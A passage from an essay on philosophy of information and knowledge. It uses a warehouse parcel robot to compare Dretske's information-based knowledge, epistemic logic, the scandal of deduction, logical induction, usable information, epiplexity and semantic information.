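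The assumption that an agent never forgets is demanding, because it generally requires unlimited memory. The parcel robot's register holds only one number, so each morning's reading replaces the last. A designer has to settle whether assumptions like this hold before using the logic to work out what one robot can learn about another.

### When the camera is sometimes wrong

With the 90% camera, the register can read 3 when the parcel is in any of the eight bays. Under the definition used by Fagin and colleagues, all the robot knows about the parcel's location is that it is in one of the bays, which it would know without a camera. Dretske's definition gives the same result, because the probability of bay 3 is only 0.9. The register shares 2.25 bits with the parcel's position, and the robot's credence of 0.9 is correct, but neither fact contributes to knowing where the parcel is under either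 definition. A hundred independent readings of 3 would not change this, since all hundred could be wrong.

In *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's summary, Suppes objected that this requirement belongs to an idealised world. A lawyer's office may have information about the lawyer's travel plans without knowing exactly where he is. A Geiger counter misses some particles and sometimes clicks when there are none, but it would be absurd to conclude that experiments with it convey no information. Scientists have published measurements with estimates of error since the nineteenth century, and Suppes thought it a serious flaw that Dretske had no developed account of continuous quantities such as mass and distance.

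Suppes was not troubled by the arguments about conjunctions and copying either. The more premises a conclusion depends on, the more we doubt it, and a threshold below 1 reflects that. Copies of copies do get worse, and an engineer should want a theory that predicts this. If the camera's number went through nine further links as unreliable as the camera, a final reading of 3 would make bay 3 only about 38% probable.

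This is a convincing case against Dretske's definition of information, but it doesn't lower the standard for knowledge. Dretske said that an attendant who reads a pressure gauge knows the pressure in the boiler. Suppes replied that the attendant knows at most what the gauge reads, and he doubted that the attendant knows even that. So on Suppes's view, the 90% camera gives the robot information about the parcel but brings it no closer to knowing the parcel's location.

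### Which possibilities count?

Dretske recognised that if every imaginable fault counts, no instrument ever carries information. A spring in a pressure gauge might weaken, or a prankster might interfere with the needle. He answered that we measure information against a background that we treat as fixed, which he called the channel conditions. He compared this to calling a refrigerator empty when it still contains air and perhaps some dust, because those are not the kinds of things we were asking about. Possible changes in the channel conditions are irrelevant alternatives, and a signal need only exclude the relevant ones.

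This fits many ordinary judgements. If Jimmy has an identical twin, Johnny, you can't know by sight that it was Jimmy who came through the door, even if Johnny rarely comes home so early. If Jimmy has no twin, the mere thought that he might have one doesn't stop you from knowing. Goldman treated the barn county similarly. A façade is a relevant alternative to a real barn on Henry's road, where there are façades, but would not be in a county without any.

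The designer of a logical model makes the corresponding choice when deciding which runs are possible. That choice determines what the parcel robot knows on a morning when its camera is right:

| Faults the designer counts as possible | Register holds 3 | Register holds 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Knows the bay | Knows the bay |
| The camera may jam at 3 | Does not know | Knows the bay |
| The camera may write any wrong number | Does not know | Does not know |

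If the camera's only possible fault is jamming at 3, a reading of 5 proves that it is working, but a reading of 3 does not. The robot then knows where the parcel is when the parcel is in bay 5, but never when it is in bay 3, even though the camera is working equally well in both cases.

Ignoring some alternatives does not solve the problem of the 90% camera. An error that occurs one day in ten is not far-fetched, and Johnny may visit less often than that. The remedy works best for faults that never happen, but Suppes pointed out that physicists expect some errors to persist whatever they do, with no cause they can identify and remove. We would need to say how rare an error must be before we can ignore it, which brings back the problem of the arbitrary threshold.

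Leaving a fault out of the model can also cause errors. Suppose the designer allows only runs in which the camera works, and one morning the camera writes 3 while the parcel is in bay 5. According to the model, the robot knows that the parcel is in bay 3. The axiom that whatever an agent knows is true still holds for every state in the model, but the actual situation is not one of those states. Dretske can say instead that the channel conditions failed, so the robot had no information. This is correct, but nobody can tell from the signal alone that the conditions failed.

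### Can a reading show that the camera works?

Restricting the alternatives raises again a question about Nozick's sensitivity condition, whether a robot that knows where the parcel is also knows that the parcel isn't in another bay with the camera jammed at 3. In S5 it must, because the second fact follows from the first. A robot whose designer has excluded jams therefore knows that its camera isn't jammed, without having checked. Dretske denied that knowledge always extends to its known consequences. He thought a zoo visitor may know that an animal is a zebra without knowing that it isn't a cleverly painted mule.

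Jäger (2004), in *Skepticism, Information, and Closure*, argues that Dretske's definition of information is inconsistent with this claim. If the sight of the animal makes the probability that it is a zebra 1, it also makes the probability that it isn't a painted mule 1. For the sight to carry the information that it isn't a painted mule, the definition also requires the second probability to have been below 1 beforehand. Jäger thinks Dretske must accept that it was, because Dretske takes sceptical possibilities seriously. The sight of the animal would then carry the information that it isn't a painted mule, although Dretske holds that no signal can carry information of this kind.

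The argument does not quite work, because the two probabilities are not independent. A well-painted mule would look exactly like a zebra. If a painted mule had even a small probability before the visitor looked, it would keep some probability afterwards, so the visitor would not have the information that the animal is a zebra. If it had no probability beforehand, then by the second part of Dretske's definition, seeing the animal can carry no information about whether it is a painted mule. So Dretske can consistently hold that the visitor knows the animal is a zebra, but not that it isn't a painted mule, only if he gives the mule a probability of zero from the start.

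This makes the guarantee less satisfying. The reading excludes the other bays, but only the decision to ignore jams excludes the jam. Jäger also makes a fair point about the drawback of Dretske's position, since it is very plausible that people can extend their knowledge by deduction from what they know.

### Probabilities or counterfactuals?

The philosopher Barry Loewer raised the more basic question of what sort of probabilities Dretske's definition refers to. If they are someone's credences, the information in a signal depends on that person's opinions, but Dretske wanted information to exist whether or not anyone was there to appreciate it. If they are frequencies, we have to say which mornings to count, and a frequency of 1 might still be a coincidence. They could also be physical tendencies. The camera tends to write 3 when the parcel is in bay 3, but the definition needs the probability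 that the parcel was in bay 3 given that the camera wrote 3. It is odd to call that a tendency of the parcel, because the camera wrote 3 afterwards.

Dretske replied that a probability of 1 stands for a law that prevents the signal from occurring unless the fact obtains. That fits the perfect camera, but the guarantee then comes from the law rather than from the probability itself, and the law holds only as long as the channel conditions do.

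Some philosophers have therefore replaced the probabilities with counterfactuals. On the simplest version, the 3 in the register carries the information that the parcel is in bay 3 if the register would not have held 3 had the parcel been elsewhere. This is Nozick's sensitivity condition applied to a signal instead of a belief. Noisy sensors can meet it more easily. When the 90% camera is right, we can plausibly say that it would have written 5 had the parcel been in bay 5, despite a small chance of error. The condition also excludes the jammed camera.

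But the definition has the strange consequence that a reading can carry the information that a conjunction is true without carrying the information that each of its parts is true. One example is the statement that the parcel is in bay 3 and the warehouse is not on the Moon. The easiest way for this to be false is for the parcel to be in a different bay, in which case the register would not hold 3. So the reading carries the information that the whole statement is true. It does not carry the information that the warehouse is not on the Moon, because a robot on the Moon might get the same reading. The definition also requires us to decide which worlds are nearest to ours, which is another choice about which alternatives matter.

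### Who chooses the alternatives

For the parcel robot, the designer makes this choice. A programmer using RULER would enter "whenever the register holds 3, the parcel is in bay 3" as a premise. The compiler can prove that the finished circuit conforms to the premise, but it can't test whether the camera does. To justify the premise, someone has to inspect cameras, study how they fail and decide which failures the robot may ignore. That work already settles much of what we wanted a theory of knowledge to tell us about the robot.

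Contextualists leave the choice to the speaker, holding that the standard for saying that someone "knows" varies with the conversation. In a seminar about deceiving demons, hardly anyone would count as knowing anything. Jäger reports Dretske's objection that we could then take away people's knowledge just by raising a doubt. Dretske wanted the alternatives to depend on the knower's actual situation, though he conceded that what we treat as fixed is partly a pragmatic matter. The contextualist view has some appeal in the robot's case. A technician investigating a string of wrong deliveries and a manager planning the day's work have reason to take different faults into account, so each may be right to say something different about what the robot knows.

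Nobody writes such a premise for a trained neural network. An investigator may find an internal state that occurs only when a customer is angry, but the state guarantees anger only within the set of inputs tested. If the investigator adds sarcastic messages or messages in other languages, the guarantee may disappear, even though the network hasn't changed. If the set includes every possible string of text, probably no internal state of the network guarantees anything about the world, because someone could always type the same words falsely.

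### How a state can be false

A theory built on guarantees also has trouble explaining mistakes. A state can carry the information that the parcel is in bay 3 only if the parcel is there, so a false belief that it is there can't consist of carrying that information. Dretske's solution distinguishes the information that a particular state carries from the information that states of its type have the function of carrying. A patch of blue ink on a map means water because mapmakers use blue ink to show where water is. If a mapmaker puts blue ink in the wrong place, the patch still means water, so the map is wrong.

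Nobody assigns such jobs to states of the brain, so Dretske proposed that these states acquire them through learning. A teacher shows a child birds and other animals, and corrects the child's answers until some state in the child's head responds to the information that a thing is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the same kind of state occurs without that information, and the child has a false belief. Training also makes the content fairly specific. Anything that carries the information that something is water also carries the information that it contains oxygen atoms. But a child who has learned "water" doesn't apply the word to other things that contain oxygen, such as rust or air, so the child has not learned to respond to oxygen.

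Suppose, similarly, that engineers calibrate the parcel robot's new camera for a week with a clean lens and good lighting, until a 3 appears when and only when the parcel is in bay 3. A month later, glare makes the camera write 3 when the parcel is in bay 5. The function of the 3 is to carry the information that the parcel is in bay 3, so the robot is now wrong about the parcel. The error test requires this verdict, which Isaac's account could not provide.

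Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, called the proposal "ingenious but hopeless". He saw no principled moment at which learning stops and use begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that children mix correct and incorrect uses of a word for a long time before they settle on one, and that perhaps nobody ever stops learning. Fodor also noted that if only learned states can be false, innate states cannot be.

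His main objection concerns what would have happened if there had been glare during the week of calibration. The camera would have written 3 for a parcel in bay 5 then too. The calibrated camera therefore responds to the condition "the parcel is in bay 3, or it is in bay 5 and there is glare". If a state's content is whatever it correlates with best, this longer condition is the content, and the reading in the glare is true. The same reasoning would turn any mistake into a correct report of something more complicated. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Dretske can't easily dismiss this hypothetical case, because his theory relies on laws, and laws cover cases that never arise.

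Dretske could answer that the engineers would have corrected a wrong reading if there had been glare during calibration. Fodor thought this answer would work only by appealing to what the teacher intends the state to mean. That isn't a problem for the parcel robot, whose engineers wrote their intentions in a manual. But Dretske wanted to explain how meaning arises in a world without minds, so he can't start with a teacher who already has a mind.

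Part of this dispute is easier to settle for trained networks. Developers often stop adjusting a network's weights on a particular day, so the learning period has the clear end that Fodor could not find in a child's life. An automatic procedure makes the corrections, so we can describe each one without mentioning a teacher's intentions, but someone chose what the procedure counts as an error. A model trained on the documents that swap Canberra and Ottawa would get a worse score for naming the true capital of Australia and a better one for "Ottawa". If correction determines a state's content, the state behind that answer may accurately represent what the documents contain rather than misrepresent Australia.

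Fodor observed that we have no such doubts about a voltmeter. If its terminals are corroded and it reads zero, we call the reading false rather than a correct indication of "no voltage or corroded terminals", because we know what a voltmeter is for. He and many others have therefore tried to explain a state's content by its function, without relying on anyone's intentions.

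## Can an agent come to know something by computing alone?

A theory of functions may explain what a 3 in the register means, but sometimes the robot has to calculate before any register holds a 3. Suppose the warehouse encrypts its bay numbers so that a competitor who intercepts a message learns nothing about the bay. Each morning it adds a random key from 1 to 8 to the bay number, subtracts 8 if the total is above 8, and sends the result. If the parcel is in bay 3 and the key is 6, the message is 1. The robot stores the message in one register and the key, which it received in advance, in another. Its steering program reads only the message register, so if the robot set off now it would drive to bay 1. After a short program decrypts the message with the key, the message register holds 3 and the robot can fetch the parcel.

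The robot seems to learn where the parcel is by running that program, although it makes no new observation. But according to four of the theories we have considered, the robot's knowledge does not change.

In Shannon's theory, the message alone shares 0 bits with the parcel's position, because the cipher is a one-time pad like the one in Varma's example. The message and the key together fix the bay, so they share 3 bits with it before decryption, and the robot's registers still share 3 bits with it afterwards. No program could have raised the figure. If X is the parcel's bay, Y is everything the robot has stored, and f is any calculation on Y, then:

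$$I(X; f(Y)) \le I(X;Y)$$

By the data-processing inequality, f(Y) conveys at most as much information about X as Y does. Since f(Y) follows from Y, the two together convey no more about X than Y alone, and they convey at least as much as f(Y) alone. This argument assumes that anyone who has Y already has f(Y), however long the calculation takes.

In Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory, the sentences about the message, the key and the cipher already rule out every bay except 3, so "the parcel is in bay 3" adds no information. A theorem of logic rules out no state description and so carries zero information. On the state-based definition of knowledge, the robot knows where the parcel is before it decrypts the message, because the parcel is in bay 3 in every possible state where the registers hold 1 and 6. Under this definition, an agent knows every theorem and every consequence of what it knows,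 which logicians call logical omniscience. Probability theory likewise gives every theorem a probability of 1, and gives bay 3 a probability of 1 as soon as the two numbers are in the registers.

The traditional analysis does better, because before decryption the robot doesn't believe that the parcel is in bay 3 and so doesn't know it. But the analysis doesn't explain how much an agent gains from a calculation or which conclusions it can reach.

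Mathematics offers more significant examples. In October 2026, OpenAI announced results including a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge posed in 1991 (*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). The conjecture states that waves cannot stay extremely focused for long, according to InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026). Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019, and OpenAI's models proved it in all dimensions. The models produced the final proof on 18 October, and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, followed the next day.

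The models did not measure any waves. If we extend Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure of information to mathematics, the theorem carries no more information than "either it is raining or it isn't". OpenAI describes its manuscripts as raw research data, which people still have to turn into understanding. Even so, mathematicians learned something that month that nobody had known before.

### The scandal of deduction

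The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called the failure to explain how deduction can inform us a "scandal of deduction". D'Agostino and Floridi discuss some earlier responses in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (2008). Carl Hempel held that a theorem can be new only psychologically, since it restates part of what the premises already contain. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that in a suitable notation we could see by inspection that a conclusion follows. Truth tables provide such a notation for propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". They list every combination of true and false for the basic sentences. But a table for 100 basic sentences has about 10³⁰ rows, which is too many to inspect.

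In logics that also deal with "all", "some" and relations between things, no procedure can decide in every case whether a conclusion follows. Hintikka thought it absurd to measure information by a quantity that nobody could always calculate. He therefore distinguished depth information, which is Carnap and Bar-Hillel's quantity and never increases through deduction, from surface information, which can always be calculated. Deduction increases surface information when a step brings new individuals into the argument, as when a geometer draws an extra line to prove something about a triangle.

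D'Agostino and Floridi find Hintikka's measure too narrow. By that measure, only some deductions about relations yield information, and none in propositional logic do. Hintikka considered propositional logic trivial because a mechanical procedure can settle every question in it. But Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that recognising the logical truths of propositional logic belongs to a large class of hard problems, and most computer scientists think no procedure solves them all quickly. OpenAI's October announcement also included a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption about how slow such procedures must be, but the weaker assumption could still be true. The robot's registers hold a fixed number of ones and zeros, so we can describe the whole decryption in propositional logic, and by Hintikka's measure the robot gains no surface information from it.

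D’Agostino and Floridi instead rank inferences by how much we have to suppose temporarily to make them. If the robot knows that the parcel came on the morning van or the noon van, and that it wasn't on the morning van, it can conclude directly that the parcel came on the noon van. If it doesn't know which of the two vans brought the parcel, but knows that both vans' parcels go to bay 3, it can still conclude that the parcel is in bay 3. To do so, it has to suppose first that the parcel came on the morning van, then that it didn't, and see that the same conclusion follows each time. D’Agostino and Floridi call such suppositions, which aren't part of what the robot knows, virtual information.

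An inference has depth 0 if it needs no virtual information. D’Agostino and Floridi compare this to the easy steps in a sudoku, where the numbers already on the grid leave only one choice. The inference about the two vans has depth 1, and an inference that needs suppositions inside suppositions, nested k levels down, has depth k. Only inferences of depth 0 are uninformative. For an argument n symbols long, the time a computer needs to check for an inference of depth k grows at most in proportion to:

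$$n^{2k+2}$$

With 100 symbols, that is about 10,000 steps at depth 0, 100 million at depth 1 and a trillion at depth 2, ignoring a constant factor. No fixed depth covers all of propositional logic. In *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* (2013), D'Agostino describes real agents as approximating an ideal one more closely as their computing resources grow.

The ranking explains why some short arguments are hard, but it gives an unwelcome result for the encrypted register. If we write out the subtraction as a series of logical steps, each step fixes the next value and the robot never has to suppose anything. So decryption has depth 0, and the robot still learns nothing from it. D'Agostino and Floridi's measure depends on how much an argument branches, so it counts breaking a cipher by trying keys as informative, but not a million-step calculation that never branches.

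### What an agent's algorithm can answer

Epistemic logicians have tried to avoid omniscience by adding a condition to state-based knowledge. In the 1980s, Fagin and Halpern gave each agent a set of sentences that it is aware of. The agent explicitly knows a sentence only if its state guarantees that the sentence is true and the sentence is in the set. A robot that has never considered the sentence "the parcel is in bay 3" can therefore fail to know it. But the set can contain any sentences, so the theory can describe almost any limit on an agent without explaining it.

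Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi later replaced the set with a procedure, and wrote about both ideas with Fagin in the textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995). In this version, the agent's state includes some data ℓ and an algorithm A, which takes a sentence φ and answers "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent has algorithmic knowledge of φ if and only if:

$$A(\varphi, \ell) = \text{“Yes”}$$

An algorithm could answer "Yes" when φ is false. The definition therefore ensures that what the agent knows is true only for sound algorithms, which answer "Yes" only when the agent's state guarantees φ.

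A robot that holds the message and the key but has no decryption program does not have algorithmic knowledge of the parcel's location. It gains this knowledge if an engineer installs the program as part of its algorithm. Running the program makes no difference, because the definition depends on what the algorithm would answer. By this definition, a robot whose program needed a thousand years to decrypt the message would already know where the parcel was.

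We could allow the robot only an algorithm that looks up what is in the message register. It would then know the bay only after decryption, as we wanted. But it would not know that the parcel isn't in bay 5, since no register holds that fact, even though it could work it out in an instant. A time limit between an instant and a thousand years would be more sensible, but someone has to choose it, and a courier with a van waiting might reasonably choose a shorter limit than an archivist with a month to spare.

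### Credences in unproved mathematics

A fallible reasoner should be free to be unsure about mathematics, but the laws of probability don't allow it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If this is true, it follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. A proposition must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian must then be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Yet a sensible credence for someone who hasn't calculated the digit is about 10%. We could suspend the law until someone has proved the implication, which would permit a credence of 10%, but it would also permit any other.

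Garrabrant and colleagues treat credences as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a reasoner with a credence of 0.1 will buy or sell a share for 10 cents. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one after another. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy can be computed in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. This standard is weaker than the one in de Finetti's argument about bets, under which every incoherence is a fault, even one that would take a trader centuries of calculation to find.

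They constructed an algorithm that meets this standard. If the later digits of π are hard to predict, the algorithm learns to assign about 10% credence to any particular one being a 7. If a program only ever produces numbers in a certain range, the algorithm learns this too, often well before it could check the outputs by running the program. In the limit, its credences obey the ordinary laws of probability.

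The theory permits the robot to have a credence of 1/8 in each bay before decryption and of 1 in bay 3 afterwards, which the laws of probability forbid. However, it does not require these credences on any given morning. A logical inductor remains one if we change its credences arbitrarily on finitely many days, so it could be certain of bay 7 all this year. Garrabrant and colleagues also acknowledge that their algorithm wastes resources, cannot choose which questions to work on, and is "ultimately impractical". Even a reasonable credence of 10% in a digit of π isn't knowledge of the digit. The theory is about how to be unsure before a calculation, and the robot knows the bay only once the calculation is done.

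### Usable information

Shannon's theory needs a different repair, because its measure has no place for a limit on computing. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, add one by specifying a family V of predictors. Each predictor looks at Y and gives a probability to every possible value of X. We score it by its surprise, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the value that turned out to be correct. H_V(X|Y) is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in V can achieve, and H_V(X) is the lowest they can achieve without seeing Y. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

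$$I_{\mathcal V}(Y \to X) = H_{\mathcal V}(X) - H_{\mathcal V}(X \mid Y)$$

If V contains every possible function, this measure equals the mutual information. If V instead contains only predictors that read the message register and ignore the key, as the robot's steering program does, the best they can do before decryption is give each bay a probability of 1/8. The robot therefore has 0 usable bits. After decryption it has 3, so this measure, unlike mutual information, reflects what the program achieved.

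Xu and colleagues conclude that computation can create usable information, violating the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) denies any violation, arguing that processing only makes existing information easier to use. The disagreement is mostly about wording. The inequality is a theorem about mutual information, which processing cannot increase, but processing can increase usable information.

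Usable information also depends on direction, unlike mutual information. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from their product is much harder, so the primes carry more usable information about the product than the product does about them. Mutual information between complicated variables is also notoriously hard to estimate from the limited samples researchers often have. For usable information, Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the estimation error that shrinks as the sample grows, provided the family of predictors is sufficiently simple.

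But the answer depends on which predictors we allow. If V also includes programs that subtract one register from another, the robot already has 3 usable bits before decryption. *Conditional probing* (2021) points out that if V contains every function, two representations are equally useful whenever each can be converted into the other. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026) uses linear predictors to measure how much a text adds to a forecast based on past data. Its results therefore depend on how a program encoded the text as numbers, and count only information that a linear model can use.

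We can justify a choice of V for the parcel robot by reading its steering program. Even then, the definition uses the best predictor in V, which may not be the one the robot runs. For example, the faulty register always holds the number of the next bay along. The predictors that read only this register include one that corrects the fault, so by this definition the robot has 3 usable bits every day, even though it drives to the wrong bay.

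### Epiplexity

Usable information also requires us to decide in advance what the agent should predict. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask instead how much an observer with limited computing power can learn from a body of data D as a whole. They consider all programs that can generate data like D and calculate its probability within a time limit T. The cost of a program P is its own length in bits, |P|, plus the average number of further bits it takes to specify the data with the program's help. If P* is the cheapest program, then:

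$$P^* = \underset{P \in \mathcal P_T}{\arg\min}\; \big\{\, |P| + \mathbb E[\log_2 1/P(D)] \,\big\}, \qquad S_T(D) = |P^*|, \qquad H_T(D) = \mathbb E[\log_2 1/P^*(D)]$$

S_T, the epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), measures the structure that the observer can find. H_T, the time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random to the observer. A million coin tosses have a million bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes them as well as any other program does. For an observer limited to polynomial time, the output of a good pseudorandom number generator has about the same entropy and epiplexity as the coin tosses, even though a short program produced it from a short random seed.

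Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how much information about the data ends up in their weights. They get a rough estimate by adding up how far the network's error was above its final level at each point in training. In a more rigorous method, they train a second network on the outputs of the first. This method typically takes 2 to 10 times as long and gives estimates several times smaller, but the two methods usually rank datasets in a similar order.

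The paper addresses three apparent paradoxes, including the claim that deterministic calculation cannot add information. AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself, started with little more than the rules and ended with megabytes of strategy in its weights. To study this in a simpler setting, Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on or off at each step according to a fixed rule based on the current states of each cell and its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the state of 64 cells after 48 steps from the starting state. Under rule 15, the models soon learned to predict perfectly, so both epiplexity and entropy were low. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so entropy was high and there was almost no epiplexity. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly, and epiplexity was high. The three rules are equally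 short, so the length of a rule does not determine how much an observer can learn from running it.

Standard theory also implies that data contains the same total information whatever order we read it in. Finzi and colleagues trained some models on chess games written as the moves followed by the final position, and others on the final position followed by the moves. In the second order, a model has to infer how the position arose. With enough computing, this order produced higher entropy and higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the position-first models solved chess puzzles about as well as the others and were much better at judging which side was ahead.

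The remaining paradox concerns the view that a model can learn only what was in the process that generated its data. Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells, then hid some of the starting cells from the model. To predict well, the model has to work out the hidden cells, which the generating process never has to do. With h cells hidden, the model's error settled at h bits, the lowest possible, but the computation needed to reach it grew exponentially with h. As long as h was small enough for the model to manage, epiplexity rose too, so the model had learned something that the generating process did not contain.

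The paper also compares real datasets, using networks of up to 160 million parameters. Web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games. A collection of small images had the most total information but the least epiplexity, because over 99% of that information was unpredictable detail, such as exact pixel values. This may help explain why training on text prepares models for a wider range of tasks than training on images does. But Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that what a model learns will be relevant to a given task.

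Another of their experiments gives a reason not to equate epiplexity with knowledge. When a model had to predict the later states of rule 54 directly, it seems to have learned more and more about the patterns that move along the row and collide. A model that could work through the intermediate states did worse at first. Past a certain amount of computing, it suddenly became the better predictor, probably because it had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly. The measured epiplexity then dropped sharply, so if this explanation is right, finding the rule that governs the cells lowered it.

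We also learn little about the parcel robot from epiplexity. The parcel's bay is random each morning, so a year's list of correct bay numbers has almost no epiplexity, whether or not the numbers are encrypted. The measure doesn't depend on truth either. A model trained on the documents that swap Canberra and Ottawa would find about as much structure in them as an ordinary model finds in accurate documents.

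### Calculations that are right by luck

An agent can extract a true answer from its data and still not know it. Suppose the message is 1 and today's key is 6, but the robot uses yesterday's key, which was 5. A fault that developed this morning also makes its program subtract one too many. The two mistakes cancel out, so the robot gets 3, and the parcel is in bay 3. Years of correct decryptions may justify the robot's belief. But if yesterday's key had been any other number, the robot would have driven to the wrong bay.

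Luck of this kind is harder to define in mathematics. Nozick's sensitivity condition does not cover necessary truths such as theorems. Safety is too easy to satisfy, since a theorem is true in every nearby world where the agent believes it, even if the agent formed the belief by tossing a coin. A better test is whether the method would have given false answers to similar questions. A calculator stuck on 7,764,941,184 displays the right product of 384,384 and 20,201, but it would display the same number for any other multiplication.

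The proof of the local smoothing conjecture does well by this standard. A language model can write a persuasive argument for something false, but Lean would reject the argument at the first invalid step, unless Lean itself had a fault. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the conjecture. After that, someone who accepts the theorem because of the checked proof is not right by luck, and has learned it by calculation rather than observation. Whether the model that found the proof also knows the theorem depends on whether it has beliefs and what they are based on, and we can't determine this from how much information it can extract.

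## Does knowledge have to be usable by the agent?

The amount of usable information in a register depends on the best predictor we allow, which may not be the program the robot runs. We can also measure use by interfering with the information and seeing whether the agent does any worse. Kolchinsky and Wolpert based a definition of semantic information on this idea in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018). Their definition applies to any physical system and doesn't require the system to have beliefs, sentences or even separate sensors.

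### Information that keeps a system going

The method first divides the world into a system and its environment and follows them over a chosen period. A viability function measures how well the system is keeping itself going at the end of that period. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative of the entropy of the system's state. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium, so a bacterium whose state is very uncertain is probably dead.

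The next step is to scramble the correlations between the system and its environment, leave everything else alone, and see how viable the system is at the end of the period. The value of the information is the difference this makes:

$$\Delta V = V_{\text{actual}} - V_{\text{scrambled}}$$

If we swapped rocks between fields, they would be no more likely to crumble into dust within a year, so information has almost no value for a rock. If we moved a hurricane to another stretch of warm ocean, it would be in much the same condition an hour later. But some birds hide food in a forest and remember where it is. If we moved them to random surroundings, they would be more likely to starve, so their information is very valuable.

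This value doesn't show which bits mattered. Suppose food is in one of two places, and a system starts with that 1 bit of information and 1,000 other bits that have no effect on its survival. Scrambling all 1,001 bits does the same damage as scrambling the one about food. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore also consider partial scrambles, each of which puts states of the environment into groups and stops the system distinguishing states in the same group. Of the scrambles that leave viability unchanged, they take the one that preserves the least mutual information. What it preserves is the semantic information S, here 1 bit. Semantic efficiency is the share of all the mutual information I that is semantic:

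$$\eta = \frac{S}{I}$$

The efficiency in this example is 1/1,001. In another example, a simulated agent stands in the middle of a row of five places, one of which contains food. It starts with complete information about where the food is, or 2.32 bits. But it can reach food in any of the middle three places immediately, so it does just as well if it can't tell those three apart. That leaves 1.37 bits of semantic information and an efficiency of about 0.6.

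Suppose the parcel robot's owner recharges it only on days when it delivers the parcel. The 3 bits about which bay holds the parcel are then semantic information, and the customers' addresses in its stored photographs are not. If the robot had only the photographs, which none of its programs can read, it would have no semantic information. The definition therefore passes the use test in this case, as it would for the traces of light in a computer's casing.

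It also detects a fault that mutual information missed. If the register always holds the number of the bay after the correct one, and the steering program drives to the bay in the register, the robot is wrong every day. Scrambling the register would make it right one day in eight, so the information has negative value. Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose negative value as an account of misrepresentation, using the example of a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it.

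But harmful information can have true content. They define the content of a state as the probabilities it gives to states of the environment once we have scrambled the meaningless correlations. If we preserve only the register's correlation with whether the bay number is odd or even, the faulty robot will still fail every day, because it will always drive to an even-numbered bay when the parcel is in an odd-numbered one, and vice versa. So the content of a 4 in its register is that the parcel is in an odd-numbered bay. If the parcel is in bay 3, that is true, although the robot drives to bay 4. A single wrong reading from the 90% camera isn't false either, because the content of a 3 is a 90% probability that the parcel is in bay 3, wherever it is that morning.

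The definition of semantic information doesn't capture what the robot gains by decrypting a message. If the decryption program will finish in time for the delivery, scrambling the message and key before the program runs would ruin the delivery. By this definition, the robot therefore already has its 3 bits of semantic information before decryption, and it still has 3 bits afterwards.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also suggest that an investigator could find agents that nobody has already identified by searching for the division of the world and the time period that give the most semantic information. This might help with Flint's sealed shipping container, but they left the search for future work.

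### Foragers and bacteria

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, tested the theory on a simulated forager. It crosses a field in a straight line, burning fuel at a steady rate, until its sensor detects a piece of food. It then moves towards the food until it is close enough to eat it. Food decays, and new food appears at random. The forager dies when it runs out of fuel, and its viability is its expected lifetime.

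They scrambled the information by making the forager set off at a random angle, up to some maximum, to the left or right of the food. If the maximum is a fraction η of 180°, each sighting gives the forager log₂(1/η) bits about the food's direction. (Here η measures noise, not efficiency.) They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels.

At first, the added noise made almost no difference. Past a certain point, lifetimes fell steeply. The explanation is geometrical, because a forager can collect food without heading exactly towards it. If it detects food at a distance R and can collect it from a distance r, it will never miss as long as each sighting provides at least this many bits:

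$$T_c = \log_2 \frac{\pi}{\sin^{-1}(r/R)}$$

In the simulations, R was four times r, so the largest safe error was about 14.5° and the threshold was about 3.6 bits. Further accuracy only saved the forager small detours. Changing the forager's speed or search method did not change the threshold.

Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, review similar thresholds in other models, including Daisyworld, an imaginary planet where living things regulate the temperature. They also describe cases without a threshold, where any amount of information helps. For example, when a population multiplies in a changing environment, the mutual information between the environment and the cues its members respond to can determine how much those cues speed up its growth.

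Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Information in MC*, simulated a bacterium looking for nutrients. It swam straight ahead if it detected some nutrients and no fewer than a moment before, and otherwise moved at random. It could count up to nine nearby nutrients. Lowering that limit to as few as four barely reduced its survival, but lowering it to three or fewer reduced it considerably. Brand and colleagues conclude that not all the information the bacterium could gather matters for its survival.

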